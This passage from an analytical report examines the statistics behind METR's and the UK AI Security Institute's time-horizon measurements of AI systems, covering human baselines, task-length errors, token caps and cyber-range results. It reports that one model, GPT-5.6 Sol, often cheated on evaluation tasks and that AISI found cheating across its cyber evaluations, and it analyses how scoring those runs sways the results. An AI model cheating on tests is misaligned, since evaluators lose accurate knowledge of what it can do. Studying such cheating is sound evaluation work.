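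METR could keep adding longer tasks, but they are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. He doubts that many experienced programmers would agree to work on a test for weeks, since some would have to leave their jobs to do it.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That day it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

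This interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, with an upper limit 6.5 times the lower one, but the longest tasks can't have supplied much of the precision. If a system passed three of the five tasks of 16 hours or more, the exact binomial interval for its pass rate would run from 15% to 95%. If all five tasks took 16 hours and the slope were 1, the 50% horizon could be anywhere from about 2.7 to almost 290 hours.

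An interval as narrow as 8.5 to 55 hours must therefore rely heavily on shorter tasks and on the assumption that the same curve fits tasks of every length. Small differences in the results could also explain why it is narrower than the interval for Opus 4.6. A few more failures in separate task families or a steeper fitted curve would be enough.

"At least 16 hours" was the most useful way to report the result, because passes on long tasks support a lower limit far better than an upper one. The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* mentioned that measurements at that level were noisy. But it described the result as the model completing some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours, which a model with a much shorter horizon could also do.

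### When the scoring of a few runs decides the result

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated on the tasks. Its estimated 50% horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The higher figure is about nine times the length of the longest task in the suite.

METR normally looks for such runs in two stages. First, language models, keyword searches and staff who read through the runs flag suspicious ones. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide how to score them. These decisions make a modest difference for most models, but near the top of the suite they can determine almost the whole result.

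Suppose, for example, that a suite has 31 long tasks, all of eight hours, and a system attempts each once. It passes 18 without cheating, passes 12 by cheating, and fails one. Assume again that the slope is 1.

| How evaluators score the 12 cheating runs | Passes and failures | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 18 passes, 13 failures | 8 × 18/13 = 11 hours |
| Left out | 18 passes, 1 failure | 8 × 18/1 = 144 hours |
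| As passes | 30 passes, 1 failure | 8 × 30/1 = 240 hours |

The result depends mainly on the number of failures, which set an upper limit on the horizon. There are 13 failures if the evaluators count cheating as failure, but only one if they count it as a pass or exclude those runs. Excluding the cheating runs therefore gives an estimate much closer to the one from counting them as passes, even though exclusion may seem neutral.

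There is no clearly right way to score a run in which the system cheats. Counting it as a pass credits the system with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the system couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody observed. Leaving it out assumes that the system cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't, and a system might well cheat more when it is stuck. Counting cheating as failure is the most defensible choice for a claim about what the system has shown it can do, and it gives a cautious figure, but that figure might be too low for judging how dangerous the system could be.

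METR's staff make this choice before the resampling, so the confidence intervals don't reflect it. Adding long tasks would help only if the system attempted some of them without cheating, or if the tasks were harder to cheat on.

In August 2026, METR's chart also still lacked horizons for several other leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR publishes an estimate only when it is confident in it.

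### The November 2026 suite

METR next responded by adding much longer tasks. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' 20 November 2026 report describes capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. Faisal, who writes for the website Paktechstan, takes this figure from a report by The Information. He adds that the long-run exponential trend has continued and that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

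Every task in Time Horizon 1.1 is shorter than a working week of about 40 hours, so METR needed new tasks to measure a horizon of that length properly. The new suite therefore addresses the most obvious defect of the old one. How much it improves precision depends on how many of its tasks the strongest models fail and how many separate task families those failures come from.

The new figure is hard to compare with earlier ones. Forty hours lies inside the intervals METR had given for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The point estimates, 12 hours in February and about 40 in November, suggest a large improvement, but the earlier one was so imprecise that the true gap could be much smaller or much larger. Changing the task suite can also shift a model's horizon even if the model stays the same, as in January, when GPT-5's horizon rose 55%. A fair comparison would use the older models' results on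 the new tasks.

METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at one of these, scoring philosophical arguments. Models made some progress on another task, designing evaluations, although METR's staff found none of the designs useful. According to Faisal, METR rated the work of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

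Faisal reports that METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are inherently much harder to study, and especially to quantify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations but said much more work was needed.

The time-horizon method is a poor fit for these tasks because it requires a clear pass or fail for every run and enough tasks at each length to fit a curve. Ratings such as "borderline above the bar" provide neither. The people who would have used the evaluations that the models designed did think Opus 5.5's were better than those of earlier models. But with so few tasks, METR can't tell whether the model's judgement has improved in general or only in the kind of work METR tested.

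## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks: estimates resting on six long tasks

AISI reached the limit of its task suite in the same month as METR, and it had fewer long tasks. Its narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained exercises in which a system must find and exploit a weakness in a target. They test skills such as reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If the suite was the same size in May, the six tasks of eight hours or more made up about 6% of it, compared with 14% of METR's suite.

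### How AISI made the May 2026 estimate

AISI follows METR's procedure with a few differences. Because it focuses on the shorter 80% time horizon, its estimates stay within the range of its tasks for longer as AI systems improve. This matters because the longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours.

AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. A system that uses up its tokens before finishing fails the attempt.

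AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks. Experts estimated the lengths of the rest, including most of the six longest.

The confidence intervals come from 1,000 hierarchical resamples of tasks and runs. METR also resamples task families. AISI doesn't mention doing this, so its intervals may be too narrow if some tasks closely resemble one another. Like METR's, the intervals don't account for error in the human times.

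AISI's May post doesn't give the number of attempts per task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used ten by default, and the July comparison used five. At five or ten attempts per task, the long tasks would produce only 30 or 60 results per model, all from the same six tasks.

### A perfect score on the long tasks

Claude Mythos Preview passed all six long tasks on every attempt, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time. It sometimes failed the sixth with the cap, but always passed it when AISI removed the cap.

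A perfect score on six tasks is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 54%, well below the 80% that AISI's measure requires. A system with exactly an 80% chance on each task would pass all six about a quarter of the time. Evaluators would need 17 independent passes in a row before the exact binomial interval excluded a pass rate of 80%.

A single task can also change the estimate substantially. If all six tasks take eight hours, the slope is 1, and no other tasks affect the fit, a system that passes four of them has an 80% horizon of four hours, and one that passes five has a horizon of ten hours. The formula gives no finite horizon for a system that passes all six.

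Shorter tasks keep the real estimates finite. Mythos Preview never failed a task of eight hours or more, so any failures that limit its horizon must come from shorter tasks. GPT-5.5 sometimes or always failed only one long task under the cap, and about 37% of resamples would omit that task. AISI reported very wide upper error bars for both models and said its tasks were too short to show how quickly the models' success rates would fall on longer work.

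### The token cap

Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. The cap causes some failures and lets AISI test new models under the same conditions as old ones. It is a reasonable way to continue the series of measurements while harder tasks are in preparation.

But a system that fails under the cap may be unable to do the task, or it may have run out of tokens while making progress, as GPT-5.5 did on the sixth task. A new model that does the same work with fewer tokens will also get a longer horizon, even if it can't solve any task that the previous model couldn't solve without the cap. In that case, the longer horizon reflects a real improvement in efficiency but not an ability to solve new tasks.

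The cap affects long tasks most. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared each task's length with the fewest tokens any AI system had needed to solve it, across 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute needed thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks needed millions. AISI estimated that week-long tasks need billions.

By that pattern, tasks of eight hours or more should usually need well over 2.5 million tokens, yet Mythos Preview solved all six within the cap. This may be ordinary variation, since the tasks vary widely around the trend and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. Or the six tasks may be easier for AI systems than one would expect from their human times. Evaluators would need more long tasks to tell which explanation is right.

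AISI then measured how the token cap affects the horizons. At the frontier, the 80% horizon was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours.

The 14-hour figure needs some caution because the suite's longest task in May was only 12 hours. AISI also obtained the figure with a penalised fit, and with so few failures near the top, the strength of the penalty may considerably affect it.

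The two-hour figure is puzzling for a different reason. If the frontier in July included Mythos Preview, a model that passed every task of eight hours or more had an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about two hours. It must then have failed a fair number of shorter tasks, which would make task length a poor guide to difficulty in the upper part of this suite, at least for that model.

Money doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low cap. An earlier AISI study with Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that those attempts cost around $10 on average. At that price, ten attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $9,600 per model. Models solved about 8% of the study's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI said its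 samples were large enough to show that extra tokens helped, but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

### The doubling times and the omit-one check

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The trends report published the next month called eight months an upper bound on the doubling time. It put the 50% horizon at less than ten minutes in early 2023 and more than an hour by mid-2025, based on expert estimates of the task lengths.

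By February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 5.9 in a year, compared with 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months. Some of the difference may come from the starting dates. The later estimate begins in late 2024, when AI developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The graph in the trends report goes back to early 2023, so it includes a period when growth may have been slower.

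Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Both models were close to the limit of the suite, so their horizons are weak evidence either way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* offers a better check because it combines about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The jump for Mythos Preview was therefore probably real and not just a result of AISI's six tasks, but the evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker.

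AISI also refitted the trend, leaving out each model before Mythos Preview in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the 4.7-month estimate was not the result of one unusually high or low score among them.

Leaving out a model can't reveal an error that all the models share, because they all attempted the same tasks, with the same recorded lengths, under the same cap. Some shared errors don't affect the doubling time. For example, if every recorded length were twice the true one, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be.

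An error that grows with task length does change the doubling time. If the experts had judged short tasks correctly but put the long ones at twice their true length, the oldest model's horizon would be right, but the newest model's would be twice its true value. A 4.7-month doubling time gives 3.2 doublings over 15 months. Removing the doubling caused by the error leaves 2.2, which raises the doubling time to about 6.8 months, well outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months. The omit-one check would not have revealed the error, because every refit would contain it.

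AISI found that raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. That increase would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months. The choice of cap therefore seems to affect the estimated doubling time more than the choice of models does.

Leaving out one long task at a time would better test how much the estimates depend on the six, but AISI's post reports only the check on models. In July, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. At that rate, a newer model would do worse on one or perhaps two of the six long tasks, enough to change its horizon considerably.

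For comparison, AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's data. Using METR's software tasks and models from late 2024 onwards, it found that the 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement with AISI's own result is reassuring because METR wrote different tasks and timed different people. However, the support is not fully independent, since both organisations use the same method on a similar selection of models and have few long tasks.

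### Ten attempts at a cyber range

For work longer than 12 hours, AISI relies on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI system must carry out a long chain of steps. It had two in May 2026. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps. Cooling Tower was harder for AI models. In both, the system starts with network access and faces no active defenders. AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from the ranges because it has so few.

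How long The Last Ones takes a human is uncertain. AISI first estimated 14 hours and later roughly 20. The increase is half a doubling, or more than two months of progress at AISI's February rate.

No model had completed either range until spring 2026. The table shows the results since then, with exact binomial intervals for the true completion rate.

| Model and range | Completions | 95% interval |
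|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The first row comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), which also reported two completions in ten for GPT-5.5. In its post later that month, AISI reported three without explaining the change.

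Ten attempts per model are too few to establish that a model with six completions is more capable than one with three. Under Fisher's exact test, if both models had the same true completion rate and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). If one model had three completions, the other would need nine for the p-value to fall below the customary 0.05.

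The same arithmetic applies to AISI's comparison of two versions of Mythos Preview, from which it concluded that a later version of the same model can be notably more capable. The scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence for this on their own. The newer version's completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had managed before, add some support, but if the earlier version had failed ten out of ten attempts at that task, the p-value for the comparison would still be 0.21.

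More attempts would narrow these intervals fairly cheaply. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 30 more would cost about $2,550. But all of them would use the same network, with the same weaknesses in the same order, so the sample would still be one task. An interval of 26% to 88% describes only how often Mythos Preview would complete The Last Ones, not how it would do on other corporate networks.

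Counting completed steps gives more information about each attempt than recording only whether it finished the task. At a budget of 10 million tokens, the average on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 steps for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A pass-or-fail record would have counted all of those attempts as failures. However, some steps take humans longer than others. The best attempt in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that those steps represented only about six of the 14 human hours (43%).

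Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, differs more clearly from the leading models in average progress than in completions. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rated it significantly below the leading models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that it completed one attempt in ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The p-value is 0.057 against six completions and 0.02 against seven, so a single attempt decides whether the difference passes the usual significance threshold. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

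AISI has added to its ranges since May. Its July comparison refers to "other cyber ranges" besides The Last Ones, but AISI still treats range results as weaker evidence than the narrow suite because there are fewer ranges. In that comparison, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. It therefore lagged the frontier by about four months on the narrow tasks and nearly seven on the ranges. The comparison used a subset of 70 narrow tasks, only eight of them at the expert level.

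AISI listed no new post devoted to cyber time horizons between May and late October 2026. In July it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that how evaluators score cheating attempts can determine a time horizon near the top of a suite. On a range with ten attempts, reclassifying one changes the completion rate by ten percentage points. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. It should help evaluators use their attempts well, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks.

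### Independent cyber horizons

Other researchers have measured cyber horizons with different tasks, and their results show how much the estimates depend on the human times. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, a hobby project, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of tasks and found a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025 and a doubling time of about five months.

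The study had 552 tasks, but only 40 had lengths based on recorded human performance. Peters estimated nearly all the rest himself, mostly with help from an AI model. Each of the 40 recorded times came from the first team to solve the problem in a competition, so it was the fastest time rather than a typical one. He used these times as reference points for many of his other estimates. When a reader pointed this out, he agreed that it could be a major reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

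Each model also made only one attempt per task, and few tasks were longer than about ten minutes. A small model, o4-mini, slightly outperformed OpenAI's larger o3. Peters found no problems in the records and thought chance was the most likely explanation.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used results from a March 2025 competition in which nearly 4,000 human teams solved at least one problem. The paper put the 50% horizon at about one hour, ten times Peters's figure, for AI systems of roughly the same period. It describes this as an hour of a median participant's effort, but labels its graph as covering the top 1% of human teams. The AI systems also differed, because outside teams had entered their own agents, so the human times may not explain the whole gap.

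In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) announced a larger version with Jack Payne. They planned to make three to five attempts per task, add problems based on real software vulnerabilities, and pay a security expert to estimate times. Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published the result in April 2026. According to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), the new version had 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten professionals. The best models had 50% horizons of just over three hours, and horizons doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

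The doubling time for all models since 2019 was 9.8 months, about twice the figure in the first study, which also started from GPT-2 in 2019. The early models are a likely reason for the difference. Going back from six minutes in mid-2025 at five months per doubling gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, shorter than any task in the first study. The early end of that study's trend therefore lay outside the range of its tasks, much as the latest models' horizons now exceed AISI's longest tasks. Peters had also assigned GPT-2 and GPT-3 a score of zero on all the competition problems without running them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-2's horizon in the new study was about 30 seconds.

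The Lyptus study supports AISI's broad finding that cyber horizons have been doubling in months since 2024. It also found that raising the token limit had a similar effect to the one AISI reported. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's recent rate of progress, an increase that large would take about ten months. Its human times are better founded than those of the first study, but they are still largely professional judgements of how long a task would take.

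## Human baselines: how uncertain the task lengths are

METR also relies on expert judgement for many of the task lengths in its software suite. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 lack a valid human time. The share is 84% (26 of 31) for tasks of eight hours or more and about 20% for shorter tasks.

### Whom METR times and how it pays them

Most of the human times come from the HCAST tasks. *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's highly critical essay on the method, describes how METR collected these times. About 140 people made 563 attempts, an average of four each. METR found the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities.

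Baseliners work in the same software environment as the AI systems. METR records their screens and audio so that staff can check for cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. For the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues removed failed attempts, attempts with such problems, and attempts on tasks outside their selection. That left times from 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. In the current suite, METR typically collects about four attempts for each task it gives to people.

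Witkin reports that baseliners are paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses. Everyone who succeeds receives half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task. The fastest of them also receives their full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour and an average of five hours, each successful baseliner earns an extra $200, and the fastest earns another $400.

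Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards people for working slowly, which would make tasks look longer than they are. The bonuses only partly remove this incentive. In this example, an extra hour earns $80 but could cost the fastest person $400, so anyone with a good chance of finishing first has reason to hurry. But someone unlikely to finish first loses almost nothing by taking longer, provided they still succeed.

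METR's use of the geometric mean also affects the task lengths. Thomas Kwa wrote in his January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would make them about 25% longer. Both averages are valid, but METR's task lengths are generally shorter than the ordinary average time people spend on the tasks.

If a task has no time from a successful human attempt, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. Nobody attempted some of these tasks, and everyone who tried the others failed.

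### How far off a single time can be

Alexander Barry measured the error in task lengths from human baselines and from expert estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. For the baselines, he used tasks that several people had completed. He treated each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and estimated how widely that factor varied. For the expert estimates, he used tasks that also had successful baselines. METR had made those estimates before it had the baseline times, so the estimators could not have copied them.

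Barry expressed the variation as a standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time, which was 0.78 for a single baseline and 1.05 for a single estimate. Under a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so 80% of single baselines are within a factor of exp(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the true length. The same calculation gives 3.8 for estimates. Barry rounds 2.7 to three and 3.8 to four.

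Averaging several people's times reduces the error by the square root of their number:

| Source of the task length | Standard deviation of the logarithm | 80% of lengths are within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One successful baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two successful baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Four successful baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| One expert estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

On these figures, an expert estimate contains about half as much information as one timed success. That is respectable, since estimating takes far less time than attempting the task, but an estimate of eight hours would not be unusual for a task that takes three hours or 20 hours.

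The error figure for estimates may also be too low for the longest tasks. Barry could check estimates only on tasks that at least one person had completed, which excludes most tasks of eight hours or more. If experts estimate the length of those tasks less accurately, the true error is larger than 1.05.

### Why the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed

Random errors make some tasks look longer than they are and others shorter. These errors may roughly cancel across the whole suite, but they do not cancel among the tasks listed as longest. A task can be in that group because it is long or because its length was overestimated, while tasks whose length was underestimated tend to drop out.

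Suppose the true lengths of a set of tasks centre on two hours, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, and an expert estimates that one of them takes 16 hours. Given Barry's figure for the error in estimates, the best guess for its true length is about eight hours. If four people had completed the task with a geometric mean of 16 hours, the best guess would be 14 hours, because that measurement is more reliable and needs much less correction.

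Barry expects this effect to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest systems, because those horizons depend on the longest tasks. A system that passes several tasks that take eight hours but are listed at 16 will seem to have a longer horizon than it does.

The same noise lowers 80% horizons. If METR lists a ten-hour task as taking one hour, a system that fails it seems unreliable on short tasks. This flattens the fitted curve and shortens the task length at which it reaches 80%. Errors in task lengths can therefore raise a system's 50% horizon while lowering its 80% horizon.

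### Estimating the effect by adding more noise

Nobody can remove the errors from the recorded lengths without knowing the true ones. But it is easy to add more errors and see what happens, and Barry used a statistical method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which does this. It works as follows:

1. Start with the known noise level. Barry used a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines and 1.05² for an estimated one. He left the shortest tasks, those under about a minute, unchanged because METR had timed them in a different way and they hardly affect the results.
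2. Choose an amount of extra noise, λ. At λ = 1, the extra noise has the same variance as the noise already in the data.
3. Multiply every task length by a random factor of that size, and refit the time horizon. Barry did this 200 times for each value of λ.
4. Fit a curve to the results. Barry used horizon with extra noise ÷ observed horizon = exp(kλ), where k measures how strongly noise raises the horizon.
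5. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, the point at which all the noise would be gone. The corrected horizon is the observed one multiplied by exp(−k).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the method cut the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. That corresponds to k = 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would raise the fitted horizon by about 57%. When only the tasks that METR has kept private were used, the cut was 26%. Barry concluded that errors in the task lengths could be inflating the Opus 4.6 horizon enough to justify reducing it by roughly 25 to 40%.

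Step 5 is the weak point because Barry had results only for data with more noise than usual and had to assume that the same curve continues for data with less. His simulation results also varied widely. When he added about as much noise as the data already contained, the middle 95% of results ranged from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon. If removing that much noise has the reverse effect, the horizon could fall by anything from 0% to 60%, and Barry said he could not rule out either extreme.

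The corrected figures agreed better across statistical models than the uncorrected ones. For example, giving all AI systems the same slope produces an uncorrected horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with METR's 12 hours. After the noise correction, the two methods gave 7 hours 51 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes. This suggests that some of the disagreement between the statistical models comes from how errors in the task lengths affect them, but it does not show that the correction is the right size.

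Barry also tried a simpler test, reducing every task length above eight hours to exactly eight, since he thought several of those tasks probably took at least that long. This cut the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%, but some stayed above eight hours. He took this as evidence that gross overestimates of the longest tasks did not cause the long horizons.

The cap is only a partial test because it doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task listed at six. It also lowers the horizon even if every recorded length is correct, so the 10 to 15% reduction doesn't measure error alone. Still, it shows that a correction as large as 36% would have to come partly from mistakes on tasks below eight hours or from tasks whose true length is well under the cap.

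METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes all these corrected figures. Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the errors in their lengths. However, an unusual set of tasks could make a horizon estimate too high or too low, while random errors in the lengths probably make the strongest systems' 50% horizon estimates too high. An interval centred on the uncorrected estimate doesn't show that upward bias.

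This helps to explain why ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. Widening an interval does not correct any error in its centre. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, treats the human times as known because its author lacked some of the raw data, and warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result.

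### Whether the errors change the trend

Kwa was much less worried about noise. In his January note, he wrote that adding independent random errors to the human times had barely affected the results of the 2025 paper. Even errors that grew with task length, he wrote, would not change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

That range spans 13.3 doublings. If the task lengths were overestimated by a factor that grew evenly to two at the top of the range, correcting them would lengthen a doubling time of seven months to only about 7.6 months.

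Kwa's claim and Barry's result are compatible. Barry found that errors in the task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Kwa's 2025 paper tested only earlier models, whose horizons lay well within the range of its tasks. A 36% cut to the newest model's horizon equals about two thirds of a doubling, or two to three months of progress if horizons double every four months.

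Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, raised a more serious problem. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR's estimators could be consistently judging them too long or too short. METR could then misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The leading horizons rose from about one hour to four that year, which is two doublings. If the one-hour estimates were correct but the four-hour tasks really took two hours, there was only one doubling, and the doubling time was 12 months. If they really took eight hours, there were three doublings, and the doubling time was four months. The same error would be harmless over 13 doublings.

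ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports Kwa on the long-run trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias: METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. Strong baseliners finish sooner, so the listed lengths of hard tasks would be too short compared with those of easy tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. Testing this requires knowing who attempted which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

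### Failed attempts

METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths, although they also contain information about how long a task takes. For example, three people might complete a task in two, three and four hours, while two others give up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. If the two who gave up would have needed more than six hours, the median for all five people is four hours, almost 40% longer.

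Statisticians handle such cases with survival analysis, methods from medical research, where a study often ends while some patients are still alive. Those patients' survival times are unknown, but they are at least as long as the study. Similarly, an attempt that ends unfinished after six hours would count as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours.

Kwa acknowledged that this would make METR's tasks longer. He explained that failures were left out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Someone who stops because of another commitment has not shown that the task is hard, and survival analysis can mislead if people tend to stop for reasons related to how well they were doing. Some people also make an early mistake and submit a wrong answer after an hour, and that hour is not a measure of how long a correct solution would have taken.

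ErnestScribbler estimated that taking failures into account would raise time horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas Barry's noise correction lowers them. If both estimates were right for Opus 4.6 and the corrections multiplied, its horizon would be 6 to 18% below the published value. Both estimates are too uncertain to make that result reliable, but it is a reason not to treat the horizon after Barry's cut alone as the corrected one.

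### A small pool of similar people

Witkin accuses METR of relying on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". He argues that about three people per task, drawn from one social network, cannot represent software engineers, let alone people in general.

METR's sample of baseliners does not support claims about the average engineer. Kwa noted that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. People who know a project well can also be many times faster than outsiders, as METR found when it gave contractors issues from its own code. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of work by someone like METR's baseliners who is new to the problem.

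The small pool of baseliners is less damaging than Witkin suggests. With only three recorded times per task, the 80% error range for one task is about a factor of 1.8, but many of those errors cancel across a suite of more than 200 tasks. They don't cancel completely, because each baseliner attempted about four tasks and one slow person can inflate the estimated length of several. The problem is much worse for day-long work, where all the direct evidence comes from the few people who completed one of the five timed tasks.

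Adding more people from the same networks would not fix a bias in the pool. The direction of any bias is also unclear. Graduates of top universities may work faster than typical engineers, which would make the tasks look shorter and AI systems look weaker. Witkin argues that hourly pay slows people down, which would have the opposite effect.

A bias that affects all tasks equally leaves the growth rate unchanged, which was essentially Kwa's defence. He thought METR's choices were reasonable, admitted that other conventions could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and thought it mattered most to apply the same conventions throughout.

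That defence does not answer one of Witkin's points. Readers use time horizons to judge whether AI systems could replace particular workers, and that judgement depends on the level as well as the growth rate. But his conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance is too strong, because a constant bias in the human times cannot produce an exponential trend.

### Other ways to compare AI systems with people

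Many evaluations compare scores instead of times. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI (2026)* proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools that the AI systems receive. Such a sample would avoid Witkin's objection to METR's pool, and it suits tests of abilities that most adults have. But nearly everyone in it would fail a day-long machine-learning task, so METR's method would have few if any successful times to average.

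*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game into a reasoning test in which people and AI systems read a case in stages and answer open-ended questions. Over nine months of 2025, AI models rose from the lower quartile of the human comparison group to roughly the top 5%. Because every answer gets a score, people who do badly still contribute to the comparison, unlike METR's failed baseliners.

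Such a comparison has uncertainty from both its questions and its people. As a rough guide, if every person answers every question, the variance of the human average is:

variance = (variance between questions ÷ number of questions) + (variance between people ÷ number of people)

With 37 questions and five people, for example, the uncertainty from the questions equals the uncertainty from the people when questions vary about seven times as much as people do. Adding questions would then reduce only half of the total uncertainty. A test with a reasonable number of questions can therefore still give a poor comparison with humans if few people took it.

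Wei, Paskov and colleagues called for rigorous and transparent human baselines in a 2025 workshop paper, cited in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans (2026)*. *STREAM (ChemBio) (2025)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, lists what developers should report about their baselines. They should state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how they were recruited. They should also describe the testing conditions and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and describe any expert judgement they used instead.

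METR meets much of this standard for its timed tasks. The last requirement is more relevant to its long tasks, where a reader needs to know how someone made the estimate and how accurate similar estimates have been. Barry measured that accuracy for the suite as a whole.

### Estimates in place of timed people

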